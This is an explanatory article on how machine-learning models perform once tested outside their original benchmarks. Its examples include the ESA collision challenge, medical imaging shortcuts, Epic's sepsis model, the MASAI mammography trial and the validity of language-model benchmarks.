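The European Space Agency (ESA) held a machine-learning competition in 2019 on predicting collisions in orbit, and the results depended heavily on how the organisers split the data. When an object is due to pass close to a satellite, ESA receives a series of messages over about a week and calculates a new estimate of the collision risk from each. Uriot, Abay and colleagues (2020) explain in *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* that teams had to predict the final estimate from messages sent at least two days before the closest approach, which is about how long operators need to plan an avoidance manoeuvre. The organisers counted an event as high-risk if the final estimate was at least one in a million.

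The simplest forecast keeps the risk at its latest known value, and only 12 of the 97 teams beat this baseline. Each team's score combined the size of its errors on high-risk events with F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to missed events. The winning team had the smallest errors on high-risk events, but its F2 of 0.733 was slightly below the baseline's 0.739. Among the top ten teams, the one in ninth place had the second-best F2. A different way of combining the two measures could therefore have produced a different winner.

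The organisers had also put most of the eligible high-risk events in the test set so that there would be enough to score. High-risk events made up 6.9 percent of the test set (150 of 2,167 events), but only 2.1 percent of all eligible events and 0.8 percent of the eligible events left for training.

The winning team made use of this. Its early machine-learning models had done far better in training than on the test, so it switched to a short list of hand-set rules. The main ones moved events from just below the high-risk threshold to just above it. This catches more high-risk events but raises more false alarms, a trade-off that works better when high-risk events are common. Uriot and colleagues later tested the rules on 505 random splits that kept the natural 2.1 percent share of high-risk events. The rules averaged an F2 of 0.516, which is 14 percent below the baseline's 0.600.

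They also trained 5,000 machine-learning models on the official split, and only two (0.04 percent) beat the baseline's F2 on both the training and test sets. They then made thousands of random splits, each with the same proportion of high-risk events in both sets, and trained the same kind of model on them. When they held out a fifth of the events for testing, 67.55 percent of the models beat the baseline on both sets. The change in the test set does not explain all of the difference, because these splits also left about 173 high-risk events for training, compared with 66 in the official one.

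Even on the random splits, the models beat the baseline only slightly, with an average F2 of 0.607, a gain of less than 0.01. The baseline's own F2 varied between splits with a standard deviation of 0.044. Uriot and colleagues report that a paired test found the gain significant, with a probability of about $10^{-22}$ that chance would produce it. They call this result their strongest evidence that machine learning can find general patterns in the data.

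That probability is much too small, because all 505 splits reuse the same 10,460 events, so they are not independent. A common correction for overlapping splits reduces the test statistic from about 10 to about 0.9, which chance could easily produce. If the differences between splits follow a bell curve, the published figures imply that the models beat the baseline on only about two thirds of the splits, below the 75 percent that Bouthillier and colleagues suggest. The gain may be real, but this dataset has too few high-risk events to establish it.

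### When rankings survive new data

Model rankings on benchmarks have often carried over to new data better than the scores have. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original collection procedures. Existing models scored lower on the new images but stayed in largely the same order. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern for many other changes in the data. Across many models, accuracy on the new data rose almost linearly with accuracy on the original data.

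Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that, where it holds, someone who knows the line can predict a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old. This is a good reason to use benchmarks to discard weak models, but evaluators still need data from the target population, because they must test several models on it to find the line.

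A strong overall relationship between old and new test scores is also weak evidence about two models with similar scores. Suppose the models' new scores scatter around a line with a slope of one, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A model that led by ten points on the old test will almost certainly stay ahead on the new one. A model that led by one point will stay ahead about 76 percent of the time, and one that led by 0.3 points, about 58 percent. Buyers usually choose from a shortlist of good models that are a point or two apart.

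Rankings are most likely to hold when a change in the data makes the task harder for every model by a similar amount, and can change when the models rely on different shortcuts. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) describes two ways a shortcut can harm a model that recognises gender from photographs. If everyone in the training photographs has black hair, the model becomes less sure of its answers for people with grey hair. If hair colour was correlated with gender in training and the correlation is reversed in the test, the model's answers reverse too. A model that relies more on such a cue scores higher on the original test, but its score falls more when the correlation no longer holds.

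This may be why SARATR-X, which leads ConvNeXt on the official radar benchmark, fell behind it in Shaya's new scenes. In the fake news audit, the selected model stayed ahead of logistic regression, and its lead grew from about 1 point of F1 on the original test to about 11 points on new topics. Dismissing the original lead as too small to matter would therefore have led to a poor choice of model.

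The straight line can be misleading. *Data Curation Matters* warns of spurious predictions from models trained on uncurated text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. Such models can collapse into giving the same answer in every case, and their score on each test set is then that answer's share of the set. A group of collapsed models can therefore fall on a neat line even though none of them can transfer to new data.

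Most of this evidence concerns accuracy, and rankings on other measures can change for other reasons. One such measure is calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration was very poor in the Air Force's targeting test. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compared pairs of language models before and after controlling for differences in accuracy. The control changed which model ranked as better calibrated noticeably more often when the two models' accuracies differed by more than 10 percentage points. Some of a model's apparent lead in calibration may therefore come from its higher accuracy.

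### Fast battle plans

In the summer of 2025, the US Air Force ran an experiment called DASH-2, in which software teams had two weeks to build AI tools that match aircraft and weapons to targets. The most widely reported measure was speed, which left out whether the plans were usable. Major General Robert Claude said that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that the tools were 400 times faster.

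Some of the plans would not have worked. In *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave The War Zone the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Such a plan looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't checked the weather, and Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors take more expertise to correct.

The official account was more favourable. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". In one case, it says, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and one change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. It gives no figure for the human teams, so readers can't check the comparison.

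Even counting only valid plans, the tool's seven in eight seconds is still 280 times the human rate, assuming every human plan was valid. But the tool doesn't identify which seven are valid, and Claude said that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. If each check takes two minutes, ten plans take 20 minutes to check, longer than the staff took to write three of their own. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, far more than anyone could check. A more useful measure would be the time until a person has approved a workable plan, along with how often people approve unworkable ones.

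The next experiment, DASH-3, did measure whether plans were workable. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of human plans. This is much better evidence than plans per second, and it suggests the errors in DASH-2 were not a permanent limit.

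The test conditions still favoured the machines. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said the organisers had deliberately taken the human planners outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted all the briefing data for its software beforehand. The 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, and the published results don't include the others. So the comparison can't show whether the planners or the tools would do better on familiar problems with ordinary data. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

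## New hospitals and real users: what medical AI shows about external validation

Medicine probably has the largest public record of machine-learning models that did well on a first test and were then tested again. Researchers have moved these models to other hospitals, run them on live patients and compared patients' care with and without them. Many of the models did not perform as well in these later tests as their first scores suggested, though some did.

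### Four study designs

The weakest design is the internal test, which uses held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. External validation tests the finished model on data from a place, time or sensor absent from its development data. Most external validations use existing records.

In a silent test, a hospital connects the model to its live records and stores the predictions without showing them to clinicians, so they can't affect anyone's care. The model has to handle late laboratory results and missing values, as it would in service. A randomised trial randomly assigns patients to care with or without the model, then compares the two groups' outcomes.

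| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Accuracy on similar patients at the same hospitals | Whether the model relies on features of those hospitals |
| External validation | Accuracy at the new site, on the data collected there | Whether the same inputs arrive in time, and how staff respond |
| Silent test | Accuracy on live data at one site, undisturbed by the model's own alerts | Whether anyone benefits from the predictions |
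| Randomised trial | The effect of using the model on the outcomes measured | Whether the effect carries over to other staff, patients and procedures |

### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran one of the first external tests of neural networks that read X-rays. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on the first two sources and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives AUROC as a fraction, so random guessing scores 0.5.

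| Training images | New images from the training source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | not applicable | 0.815 |

The external score was clearly lower in three of the five comparisons. The other two, both involving Indiana images, were inconclusive because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

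The network trained on both sources had the highest score, 0.931, but that score is misleading. The network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The pooled score is higher because 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at NIH, so knowing which hospital an image came from makes its label much easier to guess.

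Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and rates every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Let $p$ be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and $q$ the share of the other images that come from NIH. If a pneumonia image and another image are picked at random, the rule ranks them correctly when the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. When both come from the same hospital it can only tie, which counts as half. Its AUROC is therefore

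$$pq+\tfrac12\,[p(1-q)+(1-p)q]=\frac{p+q}{2}$$

In this collection, $p$ is 91.5 percent and $q$ is 79.9 percent, which gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images.

A network could easily learn the same rule. One trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network identified without error which Mount Sinai department had taken a portable X-ray. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates, so even a model built for one hospital can learn this kind of shortcut.

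Zech and colleagues then changed the disease rates to test whether the networks relied on them. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5 percent of each group. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they raised the rate to 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and cut it to 0.1 percent at NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because only the disease rates had changed. Testing on several hospitals is therefore not external validation if the training data came from the same hospitals.

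Some of the difference in rates came from the labels. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sources.

### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so a network could get every label right just by recognizing the source. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a network using 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and negative X-rays from the NIH's collection of 112,120. They then tested it on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

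The network did well on new images from its own sources but lost half of its performance on the Spanish ones. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first collection gave a similar drop, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. To check other explanations, DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models and restricted the positives to patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease, as judged by a radiologist. Neither change improved performance at the new hospitals.

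They also edited the images. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the left-right markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that a model can pass an external test and still rely on shortcuts, because some shortcuts exist in every hospital. On X-rays from hospitals not used in training, their networks could still identify a patient's sex and whether the beam had entered from the front or the back. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the lung collapse. It would then score well wherever the test images included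 treated patients, but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

Later work suggests that better data collection can remove at least some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect specific shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray collections. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other kinds of shortcuts. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and shortcut learning was a major reason.

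### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want early warning. Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83 in the company's documents and related studies.

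*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model already in use at hundreds of hospitals on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of them, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33 percent of the sepsis cases, and 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It therefore flagged about 7,000 hospitalisations (18 percent of the total) to catch about 840 of the 2,552 cases.

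One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used a different definition of sepsis and its onset, so the gap between 0.63 and the developer's figures does not mean that Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Hospitals assign these codes for payment, and a code does not establish when a patient became ill. A later study by Cull and colleagues at another hospital also used diagnosis codes and got 0.83.

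The results also depended on when predictions were made. The first version's inputs included antibiotic orders, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics could raise the patient's score. If the patient later met the formal criteria, an alert that followed the order would count as a correct prediction, even though it gave the doctor no new information. Kamran and colleagues measured this effect by counting only predictions made before treatment began. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that this lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Across external tests, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, and much of that range probably reflects what the researchers counted as sepsis and when they stopped counting predictions.

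### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a different kind of model and that each hospital system can train on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. All four systems had first trained the model on local data. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

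| Health system | AUROC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version scored higher at every site than the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the developer's figures were close to the independent results.

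The results still varied a lot between sites. Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught far fewer than 60 percent of the cases at Michigan, so a hospital can't simply copy another's settings. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than of those flagged in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The model did worse at the two systems made up only of specialist referral centres. Their patients tend to have more complex conditions, and sepsis there more often begins after admission, when it is harder to predict.

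The real detection rate is lower once the excluded cases in the last column are counted. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1 percent of all sepsis cases. Catching 60 percent of the remaining 69.9 percent amounts to about 42 percent of the total.

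The result also depends on how researchers count alerts. The percentages in the table count each hospital stay once, according to whether the score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began. But nurses and doctors see individual scores, and only 2 to 4 percent of the scores above the threshold preceded sepsis within four hours. Over 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 such scores for each one that came before sepsis. Hiding repeat alerts for a few hours would reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

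Clinicians at all four systems could see the alerts, which could have inflated the scores. The study counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompted those orders, it could turn a doubtful case into a recorded case of sepsis, and the alert would then be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in the recorded sepsis rate after the new version went live, which suggests the effect was small.

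Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem with a silent test at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, covering 198,494 encounters in 2024. They compared the same stored predictions with three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for the definition used in training, 0.94 for one that the US government uses to judge hospital quality, and 0.85 for one designed for public health surveillance. The choice of definition alone therefore changed the AUROC by up to 0.09.

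The mix of patients mattered even more. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and very few of them had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Much of the overall score therefore came from telling very sick people apart from people well enough to go home, which doctors can usually do without software.

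Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their results support this for predictions made before orders for cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, another common response to suspected sepsis. Their measure of precision also rose, so this restriction may have left a smaller group with a higher rate of sepsis, and the two AUROCs may not be directly comparable. At Michigan and the other three systems, Wong, Currey and colleagues applied a similar restriction covering orders for cultures, antibiotics and lactate tests, and the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

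### The people who use the output

None of these sepsis figures measures whether patients did better. Cull and colleagues compared one hospital before and after it introduced alerts from the original model and found 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis afterward. Dutta and colleagues caution that the alerts may have led staff to record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if the alerts saved no lives. The study by Cull and colleagues also relied on billing codes, and other aspects of care could have improved over the same period. Neither 2026 study measured whether the second version of the model saves lives.

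Language models add another problem because their users may be patients without medical training. A 2025 preprint on the subject by Bean, Payne and colleagues is titled *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. *MedDialBench* (2026), which cites it, tests how well language models diagnose when patients behave adversarially.

A good model can give poor results when patients use it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a language model names the right condition in 95 percent of cases when a doctor has written out all the relevant symptoms, but patients mention the crucial symptom only 60 percent of the time, and without it the model is right in 30 percent of cases. The model then gives patients the right answer in $0.6\times95+0.4\times30=69$ percent of cases. If patients recognise and follow a right answer 70 percent of the time, only about 48 percent end up with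 the right diagnosis. Improving the model's score on complete descriptions from 95 to 99 percent would raise that figure by less than 2 percentage points.

A test of the model alone cannot measure these losses. Researchers need to give the model to real users and compare how they do with how similar people do using whatever they would normally use. Software that simulates patients is cheaper, but it only helps if it leaves out the same information that real patients leave out.

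### A trial that confirmed a benefit

In Sweden's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested a different procedure on more than 100,000 women. According to Lund University, which led the trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

In earlier results, AI-supported mammography screening reduced reading work by 44 percent and detected 29 percent more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) therefore compared interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These are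 cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with the software and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This met the trial's test for non-inferiority, which was to rule out that the new procedure was worse by more than a set margin. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 73.8 percent with standard reading and significantly higher with the software.

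Some coverage went further, such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, which says the software reduced later diagnoses by 12 percent. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it. The difference of 11 is smaller than its standard error of about 13, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly a third fewer interval cancers to a fifth more. The trial is therefore good evidence that the software saved a lot of work without a large increase in missed cancers, but weak evidence that it reduced them.

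MASAI measured what the sepsis studies could not, because it tested the whole procedure, including the radiologists. Its results apply to that procedure, so they don't justify letting the software read mammograms alone. They also may not hold in another country's screening programme, which would have different radiologists, equipment and patients. MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results when AuntMinnie covered them in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

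### Monitoring after release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned in draft guidance in January 2025 that the performance of AI devices may degrade over time. The guidance, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, says that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release.

In August 2025 the FDA published final guidance on planned changes to AI devices. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes, with performance requirements, and then make those changes without a new application. This would suit a model that hospitals retrain on local data, provided somebody tests each new version against the requirements.

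The FDA has also asked for public comment on how to measure performance in real use. Medical Device Network reports that the agency considers tests on past data and static benchmarks a baseline, not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the questions cover performance metrics, data sources, what should trigger a response when performance drops, and how people interact with the device. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is for discussion only and does not set regulatory expectations. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that some manufacturers replied that the quality-control rules they already follow are enough. Those rules include handling complaints and correcting faulty products, but complaints are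 a poor way to detect a sepsis model that misses cases, because a doctor who never receives an alert has no reason to suspect the software.

The FDA has relaxed its oversight of software whose output clinicians can review for themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. This relies on clinicians having the time and information to catch the software's errors. To find out whether they do, a hospital has to test the software and its staff together.

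## Whether a language-model benchmark measures the job

Even a poor test of a sepsis model involves predicting sepsis, but a general-purpose language model has no fixed job to test. Its developer publishes scores on exam questions, mathematics problems and puzzles, and other people then propose using the model in a hospital ward, a military headquarters or a control tower. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes growing interest in using such models in air traffic management. Even without contamination or broken tests, an exam score supports these proposals only if the exam measures what the job requires.

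### Construct validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines the construct validity of a language-model benchmark as the degree to which its score provides evidence for claims about the ability of interest. The term comes from psychologists, who faced this measurement problem first because they cannot observe traits such as intelligence directly.

Suppose an air traffic service wants a language model to read transcripts of controllers' instructions and enter them in a flight display. The supplier cites the model's score of 95 percent on a written exam for trainee controllers. The service can check three things.

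Engineers can check whether a benchmark exam covers the task, a property psychologists call content validity. They list what transcripts of the work contain and count the exam questions on each kind of content. An air traffic control exam, for example, may have a hundred questions on separation rules and none in which a controller corrects himself halfway through a sentence.

Predictive validity is how well a benchmark score predicts performance on the job. To measure it, engineers run several models on both the benchmark and a sample of real transcripts, then compare the two sets of scores. A single model's benchmark score can't establish predictive validity, however high it is.

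The score should also stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Engineers can test this by rewording the questions, reordering the answer options or asking for a different output format. If the score moves by five points, it partly measures how well the model handles wording or formatting.

### The 2025 reviews

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark creators do this kind of work. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

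Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27 percent took some items from readily available data. Most papers (78 percent) defined the ability they claimed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 percent offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

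One of their examples of misleading convenient data is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for people who create benchmarks. Creators should define the ability they want to measure, keep unrelated skills out of the score, sample items that represent the task, and disclose the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, report statistical uncertainty, analyse the errors that models make, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability. Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judge the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics.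 They are more cautious about using its score as a measure of logical reasoning.

The percentages are approximate because only one expert reviewed most of the papers, and agreement was moderate on the 46 that two experts reviewed (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. It records how people built benchmarks, which is only indirect evidence of whether the scores predict anything.

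For *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre collected about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. They started from well-known papers and followed citations in both directions. They sorted the criticisms into nine related groups, including poor documentation of data, weak construct validity, commercial incentives to chase high scores, and one-off tests of text models that in practice work with people and other software.

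A collection of criticism can't establish how common these faults are. Eriksson and colleagues recommend that benchmarks meet the same demands for transparency, fairness and explainability as the models they test, but leave detailed remedies to later work. Their concern is partly legal, since they expect benchmarks to play a significant role in showing that high-risk systems meet the EU AI Act's accuracy requirements.

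### Accuracy on these questions and on others like them

Consistent practices for evaluating AI are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from NIST, the US government's measurement institute. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set.

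The difference matters because language models often give different answers to the same question. Let $p_j$ be the probability that a model answers question $j$ correctly on any one attempt. Benchmark accuracy is the average of $p_j$ over the $n$ questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its average over the whole population of similar questions. If evaluators draw the questions at random and run each one $K$ times, the squared standard errors are

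$$SE^2_{\text{benchmark}}=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK},\qquad SE^2_{\text{generalized}}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of $p_j$ across questions, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p_j(1-p_j)$, which measures how inconsistent the answers to a single question are.

In a hypothetical test of 200 questions, a model has a 95 percent chance of answering each of 150 questions correctly and a 35 percent chance on each of the other 50. Its expected accuracy is 80 percent. The variance between questions, $\sigma_b^2$, is 0.0675, and the average variance within a question, $\sigma_w^2$, is 0.0925.

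| Runs per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy (points) | Standard error, generalized accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 1.85 |

With ten runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is 78.7 to 81.3 percent for these 200 questions and 76.2 to 83.8 percent for the population. More runs can make the first interval arbitrarily narrow, but only more questions will narrow the second much further. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

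Keller and colleagues also estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields. A simple model of this family gives each language model an ability $\theta_i$ and each question a difficulty $b_j$, and assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j \text{ correctly})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

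A language model with an ability of 2 would correctly answer a question of difficulty 0 88 percent of the time and one of difficulty 3 only 27 percent of the time. If question difficulties average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the model's generalized accuracy is about 78 percent. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses a related formula that adds a number for how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones.

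On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, the mixed model gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averaging but required more assumptions. It also separated two kinds of failure that an average combines. The language models averaged about 83 percent on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. On the table problems, their answers to each question were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. A model that always fails on the same kind of instruction poses a different problem for an operator than one that fails unpredictably.

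On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for language models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be inaccurate. If the first explanation is right, passing a licensing exam is weaker evidence that a model can do the job. An employer can assume that a person who answers the hard questions will manage the easy parts of the job, but that assumption is based on experience with people.

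Generalized accuracy also covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. Even a precise estimate of accuracy on all possible exam questions does not measure how well the model would handle a controller's live instructions.

### One wrong altitude

In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) built a test much closer to that job. The team, led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, took 500 real instructions from US and European recordings. Five air traffic controllers marked the actions in each instruction, such as a change of altitude, and the details of each action, such as the aircraft's callsign, the new altitude and any condition on when to act.

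The usual score for this task is F1 over all the items, which counts every item equally, so a wrong altitude lowers the score no more than a wrong name for the controller at the next station. Chang and colleagues asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India to rate how serious each kind of error would be, and turned the ratings into weights. Callsigns, runways and altitudes have a weight of 1.0, conditions 0.5 and controllers' names 0.2.

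They then compared two ways to combine the weights. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model gets item $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't. For one action, the linear and geometric scores are

$$\text{AR-Lin}=\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \text{AR-Geo}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\log(\epsilon+m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

with $\epsilon$ set to 0.00001 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If the model misses the action altogether, both scores are zero. Suppose a controller tells a flight to descend to flight level 240 after passing a waypoint. The instruction has a callsign, an altitude and a condition, with a total weight of 2.5.

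| Model's error | AR-Lin | AR-Geo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Omits the condition | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Gives the altitude as 250 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In the paper's example of an altitude error, the linear score is 0.68 and the geometric score is 0.02. The geometric score suits the purpose better because a wrong altitude can make the whole instruction unsafe.

F1, as Chang and colleagues define it, counts a wrong runway or altitude as an error and lowers the score. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss*, therefore overstates the problem, at least for this metric, in reporting that a model can score a perfect 1.0 on meaning and still name the wrong runway or altitude. But in an instruction with ten items, one wrong altitude still leaves F1 at about 0.9. F1 also doesn't check how items and actions fit together, so a model can get a perfect score by listing every item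 correctly but assigning them to the wrong kind of action.

Chang and colleagues tested eight models with no worked examples, then gave some of them written rules and examples, or further training. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | F1 | AR-Geo | Instructions with every action and required item right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.541 | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.720 | 0.451 | 36.0% |
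| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.487 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 | 0.109 | 8.0% |
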